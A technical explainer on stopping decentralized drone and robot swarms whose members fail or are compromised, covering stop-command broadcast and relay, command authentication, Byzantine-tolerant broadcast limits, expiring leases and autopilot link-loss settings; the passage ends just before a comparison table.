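# Halting a decentralized robot swarm whose members have stopped responding to commands

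## What halting a decentralized swarm involves

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate through local sensing and short-range messages, with no central controller. Researchers have tested swarms of wheeled, floating and flying robots for jobs such as searching disaster sites, monitoring water and moving goods. Roboticists first used the word "swarm" in 1988, according to *Past, Present, and Future of Swarm Robotics* (Cheraghi, Shahzad and Graffi, 2021). They usually expect a swarm to keep working when some of its robots fail.

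Halting a swarm means bringing every robot in it into a safe state, which may mean switching off its motors, hovering or landing, depending on the machine. The difficulty is mainly with robots that don't receive the command, are faulty or aren't running the program their owners gave them.

### One rule and no off switch

The best-known simple model of a swarm has a single rule. In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, simulated points moving across a plane at constant speed. At each time step a point takes the average direction θ of all the points within a radius r, itself included, plus a small random error Δθ:

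θ(t + 1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

The model has no leader or destination. But when the researchers packed 300 points densely enough and kept the error small, nearly all of them ended up moving the same way, though nobody had chosen the direction.

In a model flock where each point moves at a fixed speed in the average direction of its neighbours, deleting one point doesn't stop the others. Its neighbours average over one direction fewer and keep moving. Because speed is fixed, no arrangement of neighbours can bring a point to rest. Engineers who want to stop a real swarm have to add a stopping behaviour to every robot and find a way to trigger it on all of them.

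Real swarms use more complex rules with the same structure. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, flew 100 drones together inside a circle of 125 m radius, each heading for its own destination. Every drone broadcasts its position, velocity and destination several times a second and calculates its next velocity from the broadcasts it receives. No computer on the ground holds the plan, so switching off a ground computer would not stop the drones.

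Looking for a leader doesn't help much either. In *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms* (Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024), robots organize themselves under a temporary "brain" robot that coordinates the others. If the brain fails, the nearest robot immediately takes over with the same mission goals, so an operator who disabled the brain would get a new one.

### Why a member does not respond

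An unresponsive member is one that does not act on commands. Its radio may have failed, or a building may be blocking the signal. It may receive commands but be unable to carry them out, for instance because a motor controller has jammed. Or somebody may have altered its software so that it ignores them. These cases can look identical to an operator on the ground, who sends the stop command and sees the drone keep flying.

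The remedy depends on why a drone has stopped responding. If it is not receiving commands, the operator can repeat them, have neighbouring drones relay them, or rely on an onboard timer that lands the drone when messages stop. None of these works if the motor controller has jammed. That drone needs a separate circuit that cuts the power without going through the failed part. An attacker who has reprogrammed the main controller can delete the timer and any other software on it, so the cut-off has to be in hardware that the main controller cannot rewrite.

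*RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small chip with fixed software that sits between a robot's controller and its motors and can trigger a kill switch that disables the robot. If a robot has no hardware like this, somebody outside the swarm has to catch it, block it or wait for its battery to run down.

A robot may stop responding because of what engineers call a crash failure, in which it stops working altogether. For example, a floating sensor robot might lose power, stop transmitting and drift. A robot that fails this way on water or on the ground has in effect halted itself. In message loss, the robot still works but doesn't receive some messages, as when a drone passing behind a tower misses one broadcast but receives the next.

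Partial failure disables some of a robot's functions and leaves others working. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama and Wilson, 2023), a method for assuring the safety of swarms, covers cloakroom robots that lose half of their wheel motors. Such a robot can't steer properly, but its radio may still work and report to its neighbours as usual. This makes partial failure worse than a crash, which neighbours can notice because the robot goes silent.

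A compromised member, called Byzantine in distributed computing, may send false messages or act against its program. In a simulated flock of 125 robots, Gandhi and colleagues had 10 compromised members impersonate other robots and report them as standing between the flock and its destination. The uncompromised robots stayed away to avoid colliding with robots that were not there. Robots outside the attackers' radio range also went astray because they reacted to neighbours that the false reports had misled. Any stopping method that relies on what members report about each other has to cope with false reports and their indirect effects.

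A partition splits the swarm into groups that cannot exchange messages. In Zhu and colleagues' design, a robot that loses contact with the robot above it becomes the brain of its own group and keeps the robots below it. This is useful in a search mission but much less useful if the operator's stop command has reached only the other group.

In a common-cause failure, one event defeats several robots or several safeguards at once. A swarm with completely decentralized control can still fail this way, because its identical robots can share the same weather, radio channel, satellite positioning signal or software bug. During a New Year's Eve display of 400 drones in Britain, several drones briefly left their positions about 30 seconds into the show, and two fell to the ground. The accident report, *UVify IFO 1 and UVify IFO 2*, gives a gust of wind and a resulting collision as the likely cause.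 Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, argue that a swarm has no common failure point because its control is completely decentralized, which is right about control but not about these other shared conditions.

### How far a runaway robot travels

The running example is a swarm of 100 quadcopters flying at 8 m/s, 60 m above the ground, with 20 minutes of battery and radio links that lose 10% of messages. The number of drones and their speed match those in simulations by Balázs and colleagues; the other figures are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic.

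Suppose one quadcopter develops a fault and keeps flying at speed v. Some detection time passes before a person or a device registers the fault, and then some reaction time before braking begins. The drone covers v metres in each of those seconds. Braking at a constant deceleration a takes a further v²/2a. The distance it can travel after the fault is therefore at most

d = v × (detection time + reaction time) + v²/2a

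Balázs and colleagues assume a delay of 1 second and a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s². Braking then takes 64/12, or 5.3 m, and if detection is instant the whole distance is 13.3 m. (Their own figure is 26.6 m, for two drones that meet head-on and both have to stop.)

Detection is rarely instant, and the delay soon adds far more to the stopping distance than anything else in the formula. Ten seconds of detection time raise the distance to 93 m, while brakes twice as strong would shorten it by less than 3 m. If nothing ever detects the fault, the drone could fly for its full 20 minutes and end up 9.6 km away.

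Gandhi and colleagues also base their defence on robots' limited speed. Because a robot cannot cause destruction instantly, a system that disables a misbehaving robot within a fixed time limits the harm it can do. They call this property bounded-time interaction. They concede that this time may be long enough for a crash, and suggest keeping some distance between robots. In simulations by Balázs and colleagues, traffic flowed best, at a tolerable risk of collision, with the drones about 27.5 m apart. A runaway that covers 93 m travels more than three times that distance.

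The formula also holds only if the brakes work. A quadcopter falls when its motors fail, and wind can carry it sideways on the way down. If an attacker controls the drone, v has to be the highest speed the hardware can reach, since the attacker can override a speed limit set in software.

### Missed stops and false stops

Some stopping methods, such as a stop command or a vote among the robots, work only if messages arrive. Others act when an expected message fails to arrive. A lease, for example, is permission to operate that lapses after a fixed time unless somebody renews it. Similarly, the chip in RoboRebound disables the robot unless other robots keep certifying that they have checked its behaviour. Geofences and battery limits can work without any messages.

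If a radio failure blocks a stop command, the robot keeps operating when it should have stopped (a missed stop). If the failure blocks a renewal, the robot may stop when it should have kept operating (a false stop).

Reducing one error often raises the other, and the standing example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose each quadcopter should receive a heartbeat, a regular message showing that the link works, once a second, and lands when heartbeats stop coming. If drones land after one missing heartbeat, about ten of the hundred land needlessly in the first second. If they wait for six missing heartbeats in a row, and losses are independent, the chance of even one false stop in the whole swarm during a 20-minute flight falls to about one in ten.

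Detection now takes six seconds, so a drone that has really lost contact travels up to 48 + 8 + 5.3 = 61.3 m before stopping. Official British guidance, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Rotary Wing Swarm Operations* (2022), requires an emergency buffer around the flying area at least as wide as that area is high. With a ceiling of 60 m, the minimum buffer is 60 m, so a drone heading outward from the edge would overshoot it slightly. Waiting for five missed heartbeats reduces the distance to 53.3 m but raises the expected number of false stops to about one per flight.

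It is optimistic to assume that message losses are independent. A drone behind a building loses many messages in a row, and a jammer can block all messages for every drone at once. A more reliable link would reduce both kinds of error, but for a given link, changing the waiting time reduces one only by increasing the other.

Designers should not accept false stops freely, because a stopped robot can still do harm. A quadcopter that stops over a crowd endangers the people below, and stationary robots on the ground block exits and each other. Abeywickrama and Wilson's cloakroom requirements cap the share of robots standing still outside the delivery site at 10% in normal operation, and every robot outside it has to move at least once every 100 seconds. A stop that triggers too easily also lets an attacker halt the swarm without breaking into a single robot.

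### Stopping in published safety guidance

*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) lists ten questions for engineers who want to take a swarm out of the laboratory. Six cover physical harm, harmful behaviour and security, with one question on each for the individual robot and one for the swarm. The other four cover ethics, law, failure analysis and user interaction. Stopping the swarm falls under user interaction, where the question is whether users can intervene "to prevent unwanted behaviour".

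Hunt and Hauert apply the list to an imaginary swarm of 100 "bubblebots", small floating robots that light up to show pollution in an enclosed harbour. To stop them, an operator on the harbourside broadcasts a message that spreads through the swarm, and the robots gather in one area for collection. A bubblebot turns off if it loses power or has a broken sensor or motor.

This works for robots that receive the stop message and follow it. Hunt and Hauert's list includes questions about hacking, but they do not connect them to the stop message, which a hacked robot could ignore or fail to pass on. A robot can switch itself off after a motor fault only if it detects the fault. Their answers also conflict on one point, because the stop message sends all the bubblebots to one area, and Hunt and Hauert warn that bubblebots accumulating in one spot could damage boats. They offer the list as a starting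 point, though, and their example is forgiving because a bubblebot that stops working floats.

Later papers vary in how fully they cover stopping. Abeywickrama and Wilson note that the ISO safety standards for robots address individual machines, not swarm-level safety. Their cloakroom requirements set limits for operation with failed radios and motors and have a trained human monitor 5 to 20 robots, but none requires a stop command. Winfield and colleagues, whose paper builds on the 2020 checklist, write that operators may have to shut down and extract the whole swarm after an accident that causes harm. They suggest loitering as a fallback for firefighting aircraft when the swarm behaves unexpectedly, and a "stop and clear" signal for medical nanorobots. They do not specify what operators should do about robots that fail to respond to the recall.

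Standards for single robots cover stopping. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Robotics*, lists emergency, protective and normal stops among the subjects of the current industrial-robot standard. But that standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes airborne, underwater and military robots, so it doesn't cover a swarm of quadcopters.

The most explicit rules come from the Civil Aviation Authority's 2022 guidance, which the Authority still listed as current in June 2026. Operators must provide a flight termination function that can stop the swarm in an emergency, and must explain how it keeps the drones inside the emergency buffer. The Authority does not accept a return-to-home function for this, presumably because a drone on its way home is still flying and needs to navigate. Operators must also set out what happens when the control link fails, use a function that automatically keeps the swarm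 inside a set volume of air, and name a person at the site who decides when to abort. Authority staff watch a demonstration flight that includes the emergency procedures.

These rules apply to rotary-wing swarms that stay within the pilot's sight, and they depend on a control link between a command unit and the swarm. A demonstration with working drones is also weak evidence of how a drone that has stopped responding will behave. British accident investigators had already raised a related concern about single aircraft in the *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II Safety Recommendation Document*. In February 2021 they recommended that the Authority require detailed evaluation of drones whose operators rely on onboard systems to reduce serious risks, because nobody could vouch for such systems without examining how they were designed and made. The Authority replied in December 2022 that it had updated its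 method of risk assessment.

Future swarms may be easier to command. Hauert (2026) argues in *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications* that they should exchange information through global or nearly global channels as well as between neighbours. A channel that reaches every robot would make a stop command much easier to deliver, as long as nobody jams it.

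## Sending a stop command by broadcast and by relay

The simplest way to reach every robot is with one ground transmitter that covers the whole flying area. The US Army Research Laboratory built a stop system of this kind for drone tests at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes it down to the program code. The laboratory's rules required a separate safety observer and operator for each drone. As the number of drones grows, this becomes impractical, and it becomes hard to tell which drone is misbehaving. The kill switch lets one person disable any of eight drones, or all of them at once.

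### The Army's kill switch

Each drone carries an air unit with its own radio, processor and battery, separate from the drone's other electronics. The processor controls a solid-state relay, an electronic switch in the flight controller's power line. When the relay opens, the flight controller loses power and the drone crashes. The air unit works even if the flight controller has frozen. It should also work if an attacker has altered the flight software, because that software has no connection to the air unit.

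The operator on the ground has a box with a numbered switch for each drone, a kill-all switch and rows of lights. The box broadcasts a heartbeat request 6.67 times a second, and the air unit on each drone replies with its number, which keeps that drone's light on. If the operator flips the kill-all switch, the box broadcasts a kill command at the same rate for as long as the switch stays on. Each air unit that receives the command cuts its drone's power and sends back a confirmation, which turns on another light. The kill-all switch overrides all the others, so an operator who can't identify the faulty drone can bring down every drone.

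Marshall and Everson tested the system on a bench and in a field. On the bench they connected all eight air units, with an indicator light in place of each power switch, and every kill command took effect within a fraction of a second. In the field they used three air units. They attached one to a drone on the ground 7 m away with its rotors spinning. The command cut power to the drone's flight controller just as quickly, but the rotors kept spinning for about 2.5 seconds. Then they put an air unit with a light in the cab of a truck and drove it to the far end of the field, 664 m from the ground station. The command still worked there. The heartbeat dropped out several times, for up to a few seconds, until they adjusted the ground antenna.

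They never tested the system on a flying drone. They expected the link to be better in the air than along the ground, but called this unverified and recommended checking the range before relying on the system for safety. The radio's specified range is 28 km in clear line of sight, about 42 times the distance they tested.

The tests revealed a weakness in the return channel. When all eight units answered at once, the ground radio might pick up only four of the answers, apparently at random, so some confirmation lights came on late. The kill commands arrived without noticeable delay, which makes sense because they came from a single transmitter, while the eight air units had to compete for the channel when they answered together. If this design were scaled up to 100 drones, it would probably be easier to stop them than to find out which ones had stopped. The radios also crashed if 21 messages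 of 19 bytes arrived at the same time. The designers avoided this by making every message one byte long, and they recommend a different radio for more than eight drones.

A more serious limitation is that a drone that loses contact keeps its power and flies on, because the power switch is closed by default and opens only on command. Marshall and Everson chose this deliberately, so that a flat battery in an air unit or a fault in the ground station would not bring down a healthy drone. The design avoids false stops but allows missed ones. This matters because the laboratory wanted the kill switch mainly for drones that fly away, and those drones are heading for the edge of radio range. The operator would see the drone's heartbeat light go out after about 2.3 seconds without a signal, but could do nothing more.

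*Athena* (2026) describes a tracked rescue robot whose remote emergency stop has the opposite default, cutting motor power after 300 ms without a message. It uses three radio links in parallel: Bluetooth, a Wi-Fi-like protocol called ESP-NOW, and LoRa, which is slower but has a longer range. The developers timed 1,000 switchings in each of five settings. The delay averaged 8 ms at 12 m in the open and 33 ms through a stone wall, where the worst case was 128 ms. With LoRa alone, the delay was about 250 ms, during which a quadcopter at 8 m/s would fly 2 m. The tests covered only short distances and a single robot, but they show that radio delay over a direct link adds little to the stopping distance.

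An operator can easily take longer to issue a stop command than the radio takes to transmit it. At a 500-drone show over a lake in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024, drones collided soon after take-off and one seriously injured a child. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the pilot considered the steps involved in pausing the show, the recovery of drones already in the air and their planned paths, and judged it safest to let the show continue. The remaining drones finished and landed normally. If a stop command takes several steps to give, a sensible operator may decide not to give it.

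The same accident shows the limits of status lights. Before take-off, the crew removed two drones that showed faults. All the other systems showed green, even though nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths. A heartbeat light likewise shows only that a link works, so a stop command needs its own confirmation.

### How many repeats are enough

Radio messages get lost, so the transmitter has to repeat the command. Suppose a robot misses any one transmission with probability p, and that losses are independent. It misses k transmissions in a row with probability pᵏ, and so receives at least one with probability 1 − pᵏ. The chance that all N robots receive at least one is

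P = (1 − pᵏ)ᴺ

In Marshall and Everson's example, four of eight answers arrive, a loss of 50%. They add that after 15 repeats a signal is highly likely to have arrived at least once. At 50% loss, a single robot misses all 15 with a probability of 1 in 32,768, and all 100 quadcopters in the running example receive the command with a probability of (1 − 0.5¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 99.7%. This estimate is pessimistic for their system because their example concerns answers, not commands.

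The chance that all 100 robots receive the command depends on the loss rate and the number of transmissions as follows:

| Messages lost | 1 transmission | 5 transmissions | 10 transmissions | 15 transmissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 40% | almost 0 | 36% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 50% | almost 0 | 4% | 91% | 99.7% |

A single transmission is hopeless even on a good link, but a few repeats fix this quickly. The size of the swarm matters surprisingly little. To keep the chance that any robot misses the command below a small number ε, the operator needs about

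k = ln(N/ε) / ln(1/p)

transmissions. At 50% loss, doubling the swarm therefore takes just one more. Fifteen transmissions at the Army's rate take 2.1 seconds from first to last. A quadcopter at 8 m/s covers 17 m in that time, though most of the swarm would receive one of the first few.

Measurements from real flights are scarce. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, surveyed 330 recent papers on swarms and multi-robot systems. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and only 1% flew more than three drones outdoors. They flew eight quadcopters outdoors themselves, using mesh radios of the same XBee brand that the Army used. On average, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. Messages took an average of 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to arrive in the first round of flights, and the slowest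 in the second round took 2.77 seconds. Delays varied much more for two of the drones than for the others, although all eight had identical hardware and software.

Phillips and colleagues calculate that five messages in a row give a 99% chance that at least one arrives. This is correct for a single link, but stopping a swarm requires the command to reach every drone. At the same loss rate, five transmissions have a 92% chance of reaching all eight drones and a 36% chance of reaching all of 100 drones. Ten transmissions would raise the chance for 100 drones to 99%.

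These losses occurred while all eight drones were broadcasting their predicted positions twice a second. A stop command sent alone on a quiet channel should be less likely to be lost, but the drones keep broadcasting when the operator sends one, which is a good reason to give the stop command its own radio. Phillips and colleagues fitted every drone with a second, long-range radio used only for contact with the ground station.

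The formula also relies heavily on losses being independent. Suppose each of the 100 robots has a 1% chance of being out of reach behind a building for the whole series of transmissions. The chance that all of them receive the command then can't exceed 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, however many times the transmitter repeats it. If the probability of being out of reach is s, the ceiling is (1 − s)ᴺ for any k. This ceiling falls as N grows, so in this respect a large swarm is harder to stop than a small one.

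Spreading the repeats over a longer time helps reach drones that are only briefly in a radio shadow. A drone at 8 m/s takes five seconds to fly past a 40 m building, so a 2.1-second burst could fall entirely within the shadow. The Army's box avoids this by transmitting until the operator switches it off. Continuous transmission still won't reach a drone that hovers behind the building or has a broken receiver.

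If a jammer drowns out the command across the whole flying area, p is 1 for every robot and repeating the command does not help. Adding a second radio on a different frequency band means the attacker has to jam both bands, which is harder but still possible.

### Passing the command from robot to robot

A drone behind a building may be in clear view of another drone. If every robot that receives the stop command also retransmits it, the command can travel round the building, and beyond the range of the ground transmitter. The usual method is flooding:

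1. The ground station transmits the command with a serial number, and the robots within range receive it.
2. Each robot that receives this number for the first time stores the command and starts to stop.
3. From the next round on, it retransmits the command to all its neighbours, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Robots that already have the command disregard further copies.

If no messages get lost, the command reaches every working robot within h hops of the ground station after h rounds. *Local Distributed Computation under Crash Failures* (2026) shows that if robots fail during this process, then after enough rounds, either all or none of the robots in each connected group of survivors will have received the command. The operator can therefore fail to reach a whole group, for instance if the only robot linking that group to the rest fails before passing the command on.

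Flooding produces a lot of traffic. When 100 robots within range of each other retransmit at once, their signals interfere, much as the eight confirmations did in the Army's tests, so engineers usually have each robot wait a short random time before retransmitting.

Gossip reduces the traffic further. In each round, every robot that has the command passes it to one neighbour chosen at random. If every robot could reach every other, the number with the command would roughly double each round until about half of them had it. After that, most of the robots chosen would already have it, and the number without it would shrink by a factor of about 2.7 per round. Reaching all N robots would take roughly log₂N + ln N rounds, or about 11 for 100 robots. It takes longer if radio range is short, because the command has to pass through the robots in between. A robot may also receive the command late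 because, by chance, no neighbour chooses it for several rounds. Flooding seems worth the extra traffic for a command that is a few bytes long and that a swarm may receive once in its working life.

The tradeoff between broadcast and relay is different for larger messages, such as software updates. *SwarmUpdate* (2025) evaluated methods of relaying these updates through swarms of 20 to 500 drones. Traffic per drone fell as the swarm grew but rose with the share of drones that failed, for every method tested. Drones may well be failing when a swarm needs an emergency stop.

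Relaying confirmations back to the operator is harder than relaying the command, because each robot's confirmation is a different message. *Stochastic Filtering for Quorum Sensing in Robot Swarms under Anonymous Communication* (2026) examined robots that pass on each other's messages and keep them in a small memory. When new messages replaced the oldest, the memories soon filled with repeats from immediate neighbours. Repeats of a stop command do no harm, since all copies are the same, but repeated confirmations from neighbours would displace those from distant robots, which the operator needs most.

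The command takes about the number of hops multiplied by the relay interval to cross the swarm. The relay interval is the time each robot takes to receive the message and send it on. Most radios receive the entire message, check it for errors and wait for a free channel before they retransmit. *RF-Zero-Wire* (Liu, Belogaev and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes about 15 ms per hop with the industrial standards WirelessHART and 6TiSCH. A method called Glossy needs only about 0.5 ms per hop, because neighbouring devices send the same message simultaneously. Their clocks must agree to within half a microsecond for the signals to reinforce each other.

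Liu and colleagues propose forwarding each symbol (the smallest unit of the radio signal) as it arrives. In their simulations, calibrated with real radios, a 4-byte message crossed five hops in less than 1 ms. In *AirSwarm* (2025), a command sent over ordinary Wi-Fi took 4 to 66 ms, and 26 ms on average, to reach a small drone hovering 10 m away.

For a command that needs ten hops, these intervals give the following delays, with the distance a quadcopter at 8 m/s flies in the meantime:

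| Relay interval | Delay over ten hops | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms (Glossy) | 5 ms | 4 cm |
| 15 ms (industrial standards) | 0.15 s | 1.2 m |
| 26 ms (Wi-Fi, average) | 0.26 s | 2.1 m |
| 150 ms (the Army's transmission interval) | 1.5 s | 12 m |
| 600 ms (slow average for eight drones in flight) | 6 s | 48 m |

In the last row, reaction time and braking bring the total to 61.3 m, just over the 60 m buffer in the running example. This total doesn't include delays from lost messages. If 40% of messages fail and each robot can receive from only one neighbour, a hop takes 1.7 attempts on average and the delay grows to ten seconds.

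In a denser swarm, a robot is less likely to miss a relayed stop command. If five neighbours retransmit the command and each transmission has an independent 40% chance of failing, the robot has about a 1% chance of missing all five. One neighbour sending five times would give the robot as many chances to receive the command, but a single building is less likely to block five neighbours sending from different places.

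How dense does a swarm have to be for relaying to work? Suppose N robots are scattered at random over an area A and each has a radio range R. A robot then has on average

d = NπR²/A

neighbours, and it has none at all with a probability of about e⁻ᵈ. The expected number of isolated robots is Ne⁻ᵈ. For 100 robots, an average of 4.6 neighbours leaves about one robot isolated, while 9.2 neighbours reduce the expected number to 0.01. Small clusters can also break away, but in large random networks isolated robots are usually the last obstacle to a connected whole.

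One hundred drones in a circle of 125 m radius, as in the flights by Balázs and colleagues, would need a radio range of only 38 m to average 9.2 neighbours each. Spread over a square kilometre, they would need 171 m. The range needed in practice is somewhat higher because robots near the edge have fewer neighbours than average. Real swarms also bunch up, so a high average does not guarantee that the whole swarm is connected. Robots in two tight groups a kilometre apart can each have plenty of neighbours with no link between the groups.

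A robot has to keep its radio on after its motors stop. If it shuts down completely, it leaves a gap, and robots that depended on it may never receive the command. The robots nearest the transmitter stop first, so the gaps open in the region the command has to cross. Retransmitting once before shutting down isn't enough when a large share of messages fail. The radio should preferably run on a separate battery. The Army's air units already have one, and their radios can form a relaying network, but Marshall and Everson left that feature for future work. Landing may also weaken the relay if hills, buildings and people block signals that would have passed above them.

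Recent field experience with swarm messages is encouraging but limited. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026) describes three kinds of robot that used 2.4 GHz radios while performing for audiences. Spectators could block the signals, and their phones used the same band. The robots' behaviours kept working throughout, but the team did not systematically measure message loss or delay. The performances also did not test how a command spreads among robots that can reach only their neighbours, because every robot could receive every other robot's messages.

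### Proving that the command is genuine

Anybody with a suitable transmitter can try to send a stop command. In the Army's published program, an air unit cuts the power whenever its radio delivers a byte with the right value, and the program doesn't check who sent it. That may be acceptable on a closed test range, but it would be dangerous in a swarm that relays commands, because the robots would spread a forged stop far beyond the attacker's radio range.

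One remedy is a secret key that the operator shares with every robot. However, capturing a single robot exposes the key, and the operator then has to replace it on all the others. *Authentication and Handover Challenges and Methods for Drone Swarms* (2022) discusses a scheme that creates a new group key each time a drone joins. All the drones take part in rebuilding the key, which according to the review is too much overhead for a swarm whose membership keeps changing.

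A digital signature removes the need for a shared secret. The operator signs the command with a private key kept on the ground, and each robot checks the signature with the matching public key. A captured robot holds only the public key, which cannot be used to sign commands. The signed message should include a flight number or a time, or an attacker could record a stop command and replay it later.

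If "stop" is the only command the operator needs to authenticate, a stop code is simpler. Before take-off, the operator picks a long random number s and calculates its hash, h = H(s), where H is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. The operator loads h into every robot and keeps s secret. To stop the swarm, the operator broadcasts s. Each robot hashes the number it receives and stops if the result matches h. An attacker who takes a robot apart finds h but can't work out s from it.

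The code works only once, because the broadcast makes it public. This hardly matters for a stop command, since anyone who picks up the code can use it only to stop robots the operator already wanted to stop, and the operator loads a new one before the next flight. The operator needs a separate code for each robot to stop them individually, and another for a command to resume. A stop code can be as short as 16 bytes, against 64 for a common type of signature, so repeating it takes little airtime. Signatures are worth the extra length when the operator wants to add instructions, such as where to land.

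A separate air unit should verify the code, out of reach of an attacker who has altered the main controller. The unit could then cut the power on its own.

### Relays that withhold or falsify the command

Compromised robots can't block a command that the others receive directly from the ground. But robots in shadow or out of range depend on relays, and a compromised relay can withhold the command or, if commands carry no proof of origin, pass on a false one. If robots accept a stop from any single neighbour, one compromised robot can halt the swarm. If they wait until several neighbours agree, compromised robots can try to prevent the stop by keeping that number too low.

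Bhandari and Vaidya (2005), in *On Reliable Broadcast in a Radio Network*, worked out exactly how many compromised relays a broadcast can tolerate in a simplified setting. The robots stand on an endless square grid, and each can reach every robot up to r steps away, horizontally, vertically or both. Its neighbourhood is thus a square of (2r + 1)² robots, itself included. The attacker chooses which robots to compromise, with at most t in any neighbourhood. Koo had proved in 2004 that no method of unsigned broadcast can succeed once t reaches r(2r + 1)/2. Bhandari and Vaidya found one that works whenever

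t < r(2r + 1)/2

so this is the exact limit. It comes to slightly less than a quarter of each neighbourhood. With r = 3, for example, a neighbourhood has 49 robots and up to 10 may be compromised.

The method counts independent reports. Robots next to the source accept its message directly and announce that they have accepted it. Other robots forward these announcements over up to four hops, each adding its own identity. A robot further out treats an announcement as reliable if it arrives directly, or through t + 1 paths that lie in one neighbourhood and share no robots. The robot accepts the message once it has reliable announcements from t + 1 robots in a single neighbourhood. At most t robots in a neighbourhood are compromised, so at least one of the paths and at least one of the announcing robots must be uncompromised.

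A much simpler rule is to accept a message once t + 1 neighbours have reported it. Bhandari and Vaidya proved that this works for t up to two thirds of r², or 6 robots out of 49.

If faulty robots fall silent but never send false messages, plain flooding works as long as t is less than r(2r + 1), which allows 20 faulty robots out of 49. With 21, a strip of silent robots three columns wide can cut the grid in two and stop any message from crossing.

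If the operator signs the stop command, any robot that receives an altered version will reject it, so a compromised relay can do no more damage than a silent one. This roughly doubles the limit, from 10 robots to 20 in the example. A pre-loaded stop code has the same effect.

Signatures help less if the source may be compromised and send contradictory messages. In *Byzantine Consensus in Wireless Networks*, Lu, Liu and Ren handle this by requiring signatures from t + 1 of the source's neighbours. Their method works if fewer than (2r + 1)(r + 1)/2 (rounded down) robots per neighbourhood are compromised. This protection would matter in a swarm where any member may issue a stop command. Each robot has to store the public keys of all possible sources and their neighbours beforehand, whereas robots that take stop commands only from their operator need just one public key.

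The largest number of compromised robots that each arrangement tolerates per neighbourhood is:

| Range r | Robots in a neighbourhood | Unsigned | Signed by the source's neighbours | Signed by a trusted operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 25 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 49 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| 10 | 441 | 104 | 114 | 209 |

These figures are best read as upper limits for a real swarm, because they apply to a grid with no gaps, where every transmission reaches all neighbours and compromised robots can neither impersonate others nor jam the channel. Bhandari and Vaidya acknowledge that reliable broadcast becomes impossible if attackers can cause unlimited message collisions, and extremely difficult if they can fake identities. Impersonation, the attack that Gandhi and colleagues simulated, is a realistic threat. Signatures protect against it but not against jamming.

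Robots in a swarm also move, so the links between them keep changing. *Reliable Broadcast in Dynamic Networks with Locally Bounded Byzantine Failures* (2018) addresses such networks and counts a broadcast as reliable if every uncompromised member eventually accepts the source's message and none accepts a message that the source didn't send. The broadcast method of Lu and colleagues likewise guarantees delivery without a deadline. A stop command needs a deadline, because a quadcopter that receives it after ten seconds has already flown 80 m, 20 m more than the width of the buffer.

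## Permission to run that expires

A drone hovering behind a building may never receive a stop command, however often the transmitter repeats it. Engineers can avoid this problem by giving the drone permission to fly for only a few seconds at a time, so that it stops unless new permission arrives. To halt the swarm, the operator stops sending permission. A broken receiver, a radio shadow or a jammer then has the same effect as a stop command, because each also keeps new permission from reaching the drone. However, any interruption of the link can also stop a working drone.

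### From watchdog timer to lease

The simplest version of this idea is a watchdog timer inside a single robot, a circuit that counts down to zero and then restarts the processor or switches off its outputs. The robot's program has to reset the count regularly, so the timer runs out if the program freezes. It doesn't catch a program that is running normally but doing the wrong thing, because that program keeps resetting the count.

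An operator heartbeat applies the same countdown to the radio link. The ground station transmits at regular intervals, and a robot that receives nothing for a set time stops. But ground-station software usually sends heartbeats automatically, so they keep coming even if the operator has collapsed or walked away. One remedy is a switch that the operator has to hold down for the heartbeats to continue, like the dead man's handle on a train.

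A lease makes the permission explicit. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, describe it as a contract that gives its holder certain rights for a set time. They designed it for file servers. A workstation with a lease on a file can use its own copy without checking with the server, and the server can't change the file until the workstation agrees or the lease runs out. If the workstation crashes or the network fails, the server only has to wait for the lease to run out. In their example, a 10-second lease cut the checking traffic to a tenth of the level without a lease, and longer leases saved little more. They recommended short leases, partly because the server may have to wait out the whole lease after a failure.

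In a swarm, the operator takes the server's place and waits for the leases of unresponsive robots to expire. Long leases save little traffic here, since one broadcast can renew the leases of all 100 robots. More seriously, Gray and Cheriton guarantee correct behaviour only for non-Byzantine failures, such as crashes and lost messages. That guarantee doesn't cover a compromised robot, which could ignore an expired lease unless something other than its main program enforces it.

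### Link-loss settings on current drones

PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots, can both react to a lost link. PX4's *Parameter Reference* lists a default timeout of 10 seconds of silence, after which the drone treats the ground station as lost, but the default response is to do nothing. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists the alternatives, which include hovering, returning home, landing and stopping the motors. Owners can also exempt flight modes from the lost-link response.

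PX4 reacts much faster when a drone loses the signal from the pilot's hand-held remote control, but this helps little in a swarm that nobody flies by hand. PX4 also has a setting, suited to several drones on one ground station, that makes drones flying autonomously ignore the loss of this signal.

Researchers often run the swarm's program on a separate computer that sends the autopilot a stream of target positions or speeds. In PX4, this is called offboard control, and the autopilot reacts when the stream has stopped for one second. This timeout is a watchdog on the swarm program. If the computer is on the drone, the stream continues after the operator's link is lost, so the timeout isn't triggered.

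According to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* page for multicopters, the failsafe triggers by default after 5 seconds without a heartbeat from the ground station. The drone then lands, brakes or returns home, depending on its settings, and stays in that mode even after the link returns, until somebody changes it. However, the failsafe remains inactive if no ground station has ever connected. A lease should instead prevent a drone from taking off until it has received permission.

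The default settings compare as follows:

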